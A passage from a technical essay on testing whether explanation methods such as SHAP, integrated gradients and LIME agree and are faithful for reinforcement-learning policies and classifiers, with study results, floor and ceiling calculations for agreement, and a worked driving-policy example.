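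| Method | Same action, important features masked (low is better) | Same action, unimportant features masked (high is better) | Gap, noise on important features (high is better) | Gap, noise on unimportant features (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
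| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| Blurring method | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, is the best method on both masking measures but the second worst when noise is added to important features. LIME is the worst at picking features to mask but close to the best on both noise measures. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's middling results to the imprecision of random noise, but the measures also test different things. In Cart Pole, a state of all zeros means that the cart is in the centre and the pole is upright and still, so masking a feature can change the state a lot. A little noise only tests how the policy responds near the current state. Many explanation methods differ in the same way, since some measure contributions and others measure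 slopes.

TabularSHAP also differs from the others by explaining a surrogate made of decision trees. The trees may capture which features decide the action but not how much the policy's outputs change.

In Flappy Bird, six of the seven methods failed in the same way. Masking the features they ranked highest left the action unchanged more often than masking those they ranked lowest. For integrated gradients, the scores were 0.61 and 0.51. Only TabularSHAP passed, so an analyst who took a majority vote among the methods could easily have sided with the six that failed.

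Xiong and colleagues also measured stability, as the largest relative change in an explanation divided by the relative change in the input that caused it. On Cart Pole, the values ranged from 13.7 for integrated gradients to 54.7 for the blurring method. A high value can reveal an erratic method, but a low value is little evidence of a good one, because a method that returned the same scores in every state would be perfectly stable.

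Xiong and colleagues report one case in which a repair tested an explanation. Bots in the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint attacked twice before using a special move that should have followed the first attack. TabularSHAP attributed the delay mainly to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. The engineers found a bug that set this input wrongly, and after they fixed it, the bots learned the correct sequence. A second explanation method might have pointed to the same input, but it could not have shown that correcting the input would change the behaviour. The researchers presumably chose this case because it went well, so it doesn't show how often such diagnoses are right.

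### Feature importance and the return

Even a correct explanation of an agent's actions may not show what the agent needs in order to succeed. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in six simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and moving five kinds of robot. The agents in these tasks control several motors or engines at once, so each feature has a separate SHAP value for each of them. A common way to measure the importance of feature $j$ for action component $a$ is to average the size of its SHAP values over $N$ states:

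$$\mathrm{FI}_{j,a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi^{(n)}_{j,a}\big|$$

SHAP importance was significantly correlated with the agents' return in most of the tasks. The exceptions were mainly fragile tasks, in which a small change in the actions can cause complete failure. This makes sense because SHAP measures how much a feature changes the action. If a sensor reading changes the torque at a robot's knee by only a few per cent, its SHAP value is small, but the robot may fall over without that change. An engineer who wants to remove a sensor therefore can't rely on a low score, even if several methods that explain the action agree on it.

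Engelhardt and colleagues also examined how many background states KernelSHAP needs to fill in absent features. They compared SHAP values based on 1 to 100 background states with values based on 1,000. When they drew the states at random, the error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of their number. The centres of clusters of states were generally more accurate than random states. For the spacecraft, their fitted curves imply an error of about 0.16 standard deviations of the action with ten random states, and about 0.08 with ten cluster centres. They judge five states to be enough for reasonable accuracy.

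### Training a policy to handle missing information

Most masking tests give a policy inputs that it never encountered in training, and an explanation method can score well by exploiting this. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) describes a case in which other researchers searched for the smallest set of pixels that kept an image classifier's label "bird" when all other pixels were random. The selected pixels did very well on the test because they formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph.

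To avoid this, Wäldchen and colleagues trained agents on incomplete inputs in Connect Four, a game in which two players drop coloured discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. During training, they hid the colours of a random share of the discs, up to half, but always showed which squares were occupied so the agent could still make legal moves. This made the agent somewhat weaker: it won 66 per cent of its games against a search program that simulated 1,000 games, compared with 94 per cent for an agent trained on full information.

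Explanation methods then competed in a tournament. At each turn, a method explained the move that the agent would have made with full information. Only the half of the discs with the highest scores kept their colours, and the agent chose its actual move from this reduced board. The opponent was the same agent, but a different explanation method selected the colours it saw. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. In one position, the agent blocked the opponent's winning row when it saw the whole board. When layer-wise relevance propagation or random choice selected the visible colours, the agent played elsewhere and let the opponent win.

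DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and a Frank-Wolfe search did best, and about equally well. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient, and the Frank-Wolfe search looks for a small set of discs whose colours are enough to preserve the policy's output. Plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the related method DeepTaylor formed a weaker group. SmoothGrad came last, possibly because the noise it adds to a board does not produce other valid boards.

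Wäldchen and colleagues also tested the methods on boards with a known answer. They collected 500 final positions in which the agent was at least 90 per cent sure of a winning move. The move completes a line with three discs already on the board. Those discs are presumably the reason for the move, so a good explanation should rank them highest. DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation again did well, as did plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which had been weaker in the tournament. The Frank-Wolfe search did relatively badly because it often found discs that suggested the right move for another reason.

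The tournament rewards a method for finding information that is enough to play well, which is almost exactly what the Frank-Wolfe search optimises. The agent may have used different information when it saw the whole board. The winning positions come closer to testing what the agent used, but they cover only the simplest kind of decision. Using them also means assuming that the agent relied on the three discs. Hiding the colour of each disc and checking whether the move changes would test that assumption.

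Wäldchen and colleagues estimated Shapley values from about 26,500 samples per disc, enough to keep the error below 0.01 with 99 per cent probability. The estimates identified at least two of the three winning discs on at least 75 per cent of the boards when the calculation hid no more than half of the colours. They did worse when the calculation also included boards with more colours hidden, even for an agent trained on such boards. With so little information there is often no clear best move, and that agent's choices were essentially random. Training a policy on incomplete inputs therefore does not guarantee that it will respond to them meaningfully.

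This approach requires training a new policy, which is its main limitation for someone with a finished one. It can show which methods work on policies of this kind, but not whether a particular explanation of an existing policy is right.

### A games console with known wiring

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents two software versions of the Atari 2600 console that run the original game programs and serve as a test object whose inner workings are completely known. On all 64 games tested, both versions matched a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel. Unlike an ordinary emulator, they can compute gradients, for example of a pixel with respect to the joystick or a byte of the program.

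In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. But the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number that changes in steps. Gradient times input and integrated gradients would also be zero if computed the same way, so all three methods would wrongly agree that the joystick has no effect on the screen. When Maier and colleagues smoothed the calculation of the cannon's position, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement gave 35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down.

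Researchers can use the console to check explanations of how the joystick, memory and program produce the picture, but it does not yet show anything about trained agents. Maier and colleagues point out that they neither rank attribution methods nor study a learned policy, and that their gradients come from a smoothed approximation of the real machine. Connecting a policy to the console would not reveal the policy's own reasoning, but it could help analysts test the policy. For instance, an analyst could trace a highlighted pixel back to the byte that stores an enemy's position, then change that byte to test the policy.

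### When tests of faithfulness conflict

Tests of faithfulness often disagree with each other, so one might ask why they should count for more than agreement between explanations. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found that common measures conflict for classifiers of tabular data, which leaves users unsure which explanation to choose.

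Shanklin and colleagues analyse why this happens, using an example with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations on three established measures.

| Explanation | Top two features | Average squared error for single removals (low is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (low is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (high is better) |
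|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But features 1 and 2 achieve almost nothing without the others, so the score falls to 1 when only they remain. For the same reason, removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most.

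All three measures are valid, but they suit different purposes. If the features were a car's sensors, the first measure would suit an engineer who wants to know what happens when one sensor fails. The second would suit someone designing a cheaper car with only two sensors, and the third someone worried about losing two sensors at once. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of scores does not by itself show which of these claims is intended, so researchers have to choose the test according to the explanation's purpose. They studied prediction models, but the argument also applies to the results for policies. The insertion test and the Connect Four tournament both check whether the selected information is enough, while Afifi's deletion test for routing policies checks whether the decision depends on it.

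Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected loan applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values credit each of the first two factors with 2, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the purpose is to help the applicant, changing one factor at a time is the better test here. But this test misses both problems when either alone is enough to trigger a penalty, because fixing only one changes nothing.

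Black masking and random colours favoured different methods, even though both were meant to test whether the highlighted pixels are enough. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim being tested or a source of measurement error. How a policy will be used can sometimes determine which replacement to choose. Black is sensible if the concern is a camera that cuts out, but values from similar logged states are better for testing what the policy relies on in normal operation.

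When the question is concrete enough, the analyst can answer it with a direct test, such as disconnecting the speed sensor, and skip the faithfulness scores. The result applies only to the existing policy. A policy retrained without the sensor might learn to estimate speed from changes in the gap, so an engineer who plans to retrain should test the retrained policy instead.

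## How much agreement is enough

Engineers need to know how much agreement between methods to require, both when they can't test an explanation directly and when they are deciding which explanations to test. No one appears to have published a justified cut-off for policies. The figures people cite come from work on classifiers, and the reasons for them have little to do with whether an explanation is correct.

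### Published cut-offs and their grounds

DFKI's catalogue of evaluation methods cites 19 studies that check explanation methods against each other. It allows any suitable similarity measure and sets no minimum score for agreement.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, sets thresholds for the average Spearman correlation between SHAP explanations of several classifiers that make the same prediction. Above 0.7, a practitioner can report the explanation with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the explanation is tentative, and below 0.5 no single explanation should count as definitive. To check these thresholds, Thackshanaramana calculated the score from four classifiers and compared the result with a fifth, which agreed in 89 per cent of cases above 0.7 and in 34 per cent of cases below 0.5.

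This shows that agreement among four models predicts agreement with another model, not that any of the explanations is faithful. The study also varies the model and keeps the method fixed, which is the reverse of comparing two methods on one policy. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees and advises care in applying the thresholds elsewhere. The choice of threshold matters a great deal, since 18 per cent of pairs fall below 0.3, 35 per cent below 0.5 and 58 per cent below 0.7. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.5 typically put about two thirds of feature pairs in the same order, yet the paper describes rankings with a correlation below 0.5 as more dissimilar than similar.

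Another approach is to set the threshold using a simulation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same classifier and input, then compared the differences between runs with the differences between simulated rankings, which were generated by scrambling one shared order by varying amounts. This provides a scale for how much rankings vary, but it can't show what uninformative explanations would score, because the simulated rankings all derive from the same order.

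The nearest evidence on policies comes from a robot controller that takes camera images, joint readings and a written instruction, though it is not known to have been trained by reinforcement learning. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) split each task into phases and measured how much each type of input contributed to success in each phase. They repeated this with four ways of replacing a missing input. The Spearman correlations between the results were 0.73 to 0.82, and the top-3 lists overlapped by 0.86 to 0.93. Kim and Park call the rankings consistent but do not say what score would have been too low.

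### Why one number cannot serve

The same rankings can pass on one measure and fail on another, as the example with six features showed. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), a study of a feature-ranking method, gives an extreme case. It recalculated a ranking on 100 resampled versions of a data set. Kendall's τ over all features was only 0.22, yet the top eight features were the same every time.

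The number of features matters too. *MCIR* (2026) leaves out the top-20 overlap for a data set with 20 features, where every pair of methods would overlap completely. Two random rankings of four features have a Spearman correlation above 0.7 one time in six, compared with less than one time in fifty for ten features. Thackshanaramana uses the same cut-offs for data sets with between 4 and 856 features. The length of the list also matters. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), overlaps between methods varied more across pairs for the top 5 or 10 words than for the top 20.

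A single cut-off would also have to suit every claim, and agreement can vary between claims within one study. In Afifi's routing study, the three attribution methods disagreed about the top constraint but agreed about the direction of the decoder's effect. A strict cut-off would also reject a lot of sound work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median correlation in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues was below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject more than half of those comparisons, including many where both methods did what their definitions require.

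### The agreement floor

A raw agreement score is easier to interpret alongside the lowest and highest scores one could reasonably expect. The lowest is the agreement that remains when the explanations contain no information about what the policy learned. The quickest way to estimate it is to shuffle one method's scores among the features in each state and recalculate the agreement. For standard measures, this reproduces the chance levels given earlier, and it also works for measures whose chance level has no simple formula.

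Shuffling sets a lenient floor because it also removes agreement that comes from biases the methods share, such as favouring inputs with large units. A stricter floor is the agreement between the methods on an untrained policy. The analyst gives a copy of the policy new random weights, runs both methods on the original logged states with the same settings, and measures how well the results match. This adapts a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which compared saliency maps for trained image classifiers with maps for untrained networks of the same design. The paper also trained networks on randomly permuted labels. The equivalent for a policy would be training on scrambled rewards, which takes a full training run each time.

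*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. If $B$ is the number of randomised copies and $b$ is how many of them score at least as high as the trained policy, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

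If none of 20 randomised copies of the network reaches the observed score, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies, it can be as low as 0.0099. Randomising one part of the network, or using a checkpoint from early in training, is a different test, so a report should state which version it used.

As another control, which needs no new network, the analyst can compare one method's explanation of a state with the other method's explanation of a state from a different episode. If agreement is hardly lower than when both methods explain the same state, they are returning much the same ranking for every state, and their agreement is weak evidence about particular decisions.

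The floor can be high. A randomised network may behave almost linearly over the logged states, and integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give the same attributions for linear functions. Their floor might then be 0.95, higher than their agreement on the trained policy, and the analyst would need a different pair of methods or a direct test.

### The agreement ceiling

Sampling noise limits how closely two methods can match, even if they would agree perfectly with unlimited samples. Rerunning the methods with new seeds and reference samples shows how large this noise is. Hwang and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicts credit problems from ten features, explaining each borrower five times with SHAP and 100 randomly drawn background rows. The top feature differed between two runs in 43 per cent of comparisons. The feature with the highest average score came first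 in only 70 per cent of runs, so a noise-free second method that always ranked it first would match a single run 70 per cent of the time. On two smaller data sets, the feature with the highest average score came first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

For correlations, psychometrics supplies a formula for the ceiling. Charles Spearman, the psychologist after whom the rank correlation is named, published the correction behind it in 1904 to deal with measurement error. If $r_{11}$ is the correlation between two reruns of one method, and $r_{22}$ is the same for the other, then

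$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}$$

With rerun reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, the ceiling is about 0.85. Suppose the observed agreement is 0.55 and the floor from randomised policies is 0.10. The normalised score is

$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.55 - 0.10}{0.85 - 0.10} = 0.60$$

Agreement between the two methods therefore reaches 60 per cent of the available range. This figure describes how similar the methods are, not the probability that the explanation is right.

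The ceiling formula assumes that each score is a stable value plus random error, that the errors of the two methods are unrelated to each other and to the stable values, and that all reruns of a method are equally noisy. If both methods use the same background sample, their errors are related and the observed agreement can exceed the ceiling. The reruns must also vary everything that was random in the original comparison. Changing a seed doesn't guarantee this. In Hwang and colleagues' setup, the seed meant to control KernelSHAP's choice of feature subsets had no effect. The formula is for ordinary correlations. It is an approximation for rank correlations and doesn't apply to top-$k$ overlap, for which the analyst can simulate the ceiling from the reruns.

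A moderate agreement score can be close to the highest that noise allows. Kim and Park tested their sampling method on a simulated game with known answers, where its rankings had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. By the same psychometric reasoning, two independent runs would correlate at about 0.89², or 0.79. If the robot tasks were equally noisy, the choice of replacement would explain almost none of the disagreement behind their correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

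Averaging several runs of each method raises both the ceiling and the expected agreement. With four runs of each, the reliabilities in the example rise from 0.80 and 0.90 to about 0.94 and 0.97, the ceiling rises to 0.96, and the expected agreement rises from 0.55 to about 0.62.

Making explanations more stable can also make them less accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data by cluster centres made SHAP much more repeatable. But for a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features then differed substantially from those based on the full background in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent when the background rows were drawn at random. Engelhardt and colleagues had found that cluster centres were generally more accurate than random states for control policies, so the accuracy of cluster centres needs to be checked for each policy.

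The normalised score is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. With a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.70, an error of 0.03 in the observed agreement changes the score by 30 percentage points. A report should therefore give the floor, the ceiling and the observed agreement, each with an interval calculated by resampling whole episodes.

### Matching the requirement to the claim

| Claim | What to measure | Agreement needed | Further test |
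|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis to explore | Any measure | None | Check it on new episodes before relying on it |
| "This sensor matters" | How often both methods rank the sensor in the top $k$, with the same sign | Clearly above the floor from randomised policies | Change that sensor's reading alone |
| An exact ranking | Kendall's τ and the order of each pair | Close to the ceiling, with every gap larger than the rerun noise | Disturb each feature in turn and rank the effects |
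| A safety argument | The worst results by action and phase | No amount is sufficient | Simulate sensor failures over whole episodes |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its tests because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. A single explanation is enough to suggest an experiment, and a conflict between two methods may suggest a better one.

The correlation over all features is mostly irrelevant to the claim "this sensor matters", because two methods can agree about the sensor and disagree about everything else. The further test depends on what the sensor is supposed to matter for. Changing the reading in logged states is enough to test a claim about the next action, but for a claim about success at the task, the policy has to keep acting after the change. Kim and Park compared rankings by replacing the highest-ranked inputs, rerunning the robot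 and measuring how much its success fell. Their own ranking, which came from such reruns, scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by the immediate change in action and 0.28 for a random ranking.

Claiming an exact ranking of features requires far more agreement than making a weaker claim. A ranking of ten features has nine neighbouring pairs, and if each pair has an independent 95 per cent chance of being in the right order, the whole ranking has only a 63 per cent chance of being right. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall's τ for individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman's correlation for overall trends. Few decisions depend on whether a feature ranks sixth or seventh, so a weaker claim is usually better.

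A safety argument has to cover rare states, where an average over episodes is least informative, and it needs an upper limit on the policy's failure rate. If 300 independent simulated runs produce no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* offers a related guarantee for single decisions of routing policies. The method tests how many top-ranked features are enough to preserve a decision, with a statistical correction for trying several numbers. For example, an analyst might fix the top three features, resample the others 1,000 times and find the decision unchanged in 96 per cent of cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then puts the true rate above 91 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, or above 90 per cent if the analyst tried ten different numbers of features. The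 guarantee holds only for the distribution used for resampling.

### A procedure, applied to a driving policy

In this invented example, a policy drives a car that is following another. Its ten inputs include the gap between the cars, both cars' speeds, the slope of the road and a detector for the lead car's brake lights. The engineers want to know which sensors need a backup.

1. State the claim so that a result could contradict it. The engineers write down two claims: without the gap reading the car would not brake in time, and without the brake-light detector it would not brake in time.
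2. Fix the explained quantity and the settings that define the attribution. They explain the margin between the score for braking and the next-best action. Missing inputs take their values from logged states in which the road ahead is open.
3. Choose methods with different sources of error. Integrated gradients depends on slopes along a path, and KernelSHAP depends on combinations of inputs that may never occur together. Each method draws its own sample of open-road states.
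4. Log the episodes. The engineers record 60 simulated episodes and use 20 of them to choose settings. From each of the other 40, they take four braking decisions that are far apart in time, which gives 160 decisions.
5. Measure the floor and the ceiling. On 20 copies of the policy with random weights, the average Spearman correlation is 0.31 and the highest is 0.44. The rerun reliabilities are 0.96 for integrated gradients and 0.81 for KernelSHAP, so the ceiling is 0.88.
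6. Score the agreement. The correlation on the trained policy is 0.76, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.81, or 79 per cent of the available range. Both methods put the gap and the brake light in the top two in 146 of the 160 decisions. Random pairs of features would coincide one time in 45.
7. Examine the disagreements by cause. Most reversals involve the two cars' speeds, and they disappear when the engineers merge these into one closing speed. Of the 14 decisions with different top-two features, 11 come from three episodes on a steep hill, which the engineers report separately.
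8. Intervene. They simulate 200 approaches to a slower car, then repeat them from the same starting conditions with one or both readings stuck at their open-road values.

| Readings stuck at open-road values | Collisions in 200 approaches |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Gap | 31 |
| Brake light | 0 |
| Gap and brake light | 164 |

The claim about the gap holds up, but the one about the brake light fails, even though the two methods agreed on it almost every time, far more often than expected by chance.

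Neither method made a mistake. Let $c$ be how close the lead car is, from 0 on an open road to 1 at a short distance, and let $b$ be 1 when its brake lights are on. Suppose the braking margin is roughly

$$f(c, b) = c + b - cb$$

When the gap is short and the brake light is on, $f = 1$. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute half of this to the gap and half to the light. But switching off the light leaves $f$ at 1, because a short gap is enough on its own. Losing the gap reading would be worse, since a lead car can slow down without braking, and its brake light then stays off.

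The two methods handle this redundancy in the same way, so comparing them could not reveal it. Comparing the light's pure effect (1) with its full effect (0) would have exposed the problem before the simulation, but the seventh step covers only disagreements, and the methods agreed on the light. The analyst should therefore run the interaction check on every feature named in the claim.

The engineers still shouldn't remove the detector. The last row shows that it prevents most collisions when the gap sensor fails, so it already serves as a backup. Zero collisions in 200 approaches is also compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent.

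Kim and Park found redundancy of this kind in their robot controller. They selected 38 pairs of inputs from different phases that seemed to substitute for each other, then measured the pairs again in new runs. On average, the two inputs together raised the probability of success by 6.6 percentage points less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Handling the disagreement that remains

Some disagreements will remain after the seventh step, and the analyst then has to decide what to report. Averaging is the simplest option. It works well for reruns of one method, where it reduces noise. Across methods, it mixes numbers with different meanings, so the average of an occlusion score and a Shapley value measures neither quantity. It also keeps any error that the methods share. On a related problem, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averaged explanations across three types of classifier. In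 a test of how well each explanation's robustness tracked agreement between the classifiers, the average ranked first on only one of five data sets, where it tied with one of the individual models.

An average can also hide a minority result that deserves attention. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on synthetic data with four features, two of which had exactly symmetrical roles at the point being explained. The average SHAP scores for these two features were 3.90 and 4.65, which wrongly suggests that one matters more. Four networks ranked them in the same order as the average, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, reversed them.

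A more cautious option is to report only the features that every method includes in its top $k$. This removes the oddities of individual methods, but the list shrinks as methods are added. If each of five methods independently finds a truly important feature 90 per cent of the time, all five find it only 59 per cent of the time. One unsuitable method can also empty the list, as a plain gradient would if the braking score were saturated.

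Laberge and colleagues keep more information by using a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. They place one feature above another only if it ranks higher in every model with sufficiently low error. In their example, the two symmetrical features rank above the third, which ranks above an irrelevant fourth, but the symmetrical features are not ranked against each other. They also prove that any ordering this rule produces appears in the averaged rankings.

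The same rule can be applied to methods instead of models. Suppose two methods rank the gap above the brake light and a third reverses them, while all three place both above the two speeds. The analyst would then report that the gap and the light matter more than either speed, and leave the order within each pair open. This result is less well founded than for models. An error threshold defines which models are good enough to include, but explanation methods have no equivalent, so the reported ranking depends on which methods the analyst chooses. Laberge and colleagues suggest that practitioners may use background knowledge to order an unranked pair. For a policy, that would mean judging explanations by their plausibility again, and intervening on the two features would be a better way to settle their order.

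### Training a model so that explanations agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) train a classifier to make its explanations agree more. They penalise it both for wrong predictions and for differences between its plain gradients and its integrated gradients. They tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On housing data, the penalty for differences raised the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order from 87 to 96 per cent on unseen examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

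As with the modified attention mechanisms, agreement loses its value as evidence once models are trained to produce it, because a model could learn to give matching explanations that are uninformative. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding random features that had no bearing on the answer. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five for 11.8 per cent of examples with ordinary training and 9.1 per cent with the penalty, compared with over 98 per cent for random rankings. The explanations therefore carried some information, but excluding irrelevant features is a weak test, and it doesn't show that the useful features are in the right order.

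The penalty also made the classifiers more nearly linear, which allows a more favourable interpretation of the higher agreement. On a linear function, the methods that measure contributions agree because they are all correct. If the model really has become simpler, the choice of method matters less and the explanations are easier to trust. But the evidence for this is mixed, because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the classifiers about as linear and hardly improved agreement. Something besides linearity must have raised the agreement, and the study doesn't identify it.

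This approach doesn't help with an existing policy, because retraining produces a different policy, which may also visit different states. Anyone who uses the approach should treat the raised agreement as a design feature and rely on interventions, or on very different explanation methods, for evidence of faithfulness.

### Reporting only the convenient method

When methods disagree, a developer can choose which one to show. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, distinguish this choice from tampering with the model or its data. The developer may not intend to deceive anyone. With six methods, there are 15 pairs to choose from. If each pair had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the test against randomised policies by luck, at least one would pass 54 per cent of the time.

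Outsiders have little chance of noticing when a provider cherry-picks explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the provider's own criterion. They constructed a provider who claims to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoids any that alter a person's sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code and all the random seeds would find nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Eight of the first 100 cases would reveal the cherry-picking. When the seeds also varied, the restricted search produced fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one in 25 of 100 comparisons.

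Rerunning the code confirms that a result is reproducible but can't show that the provider disclosed every run, so Hinns and colleagues recommend restricting the choices beforehand. Their proposals include declaring the seeds in advance and stating computing budgets as a number of evaluations instead of a time limit. For a comparison of explanation methods, the analyst should also fix the pair of methods, the measure, the value of $k$ and the selection of states before seeing any scores, and report every pair tested, including those that disagreed.
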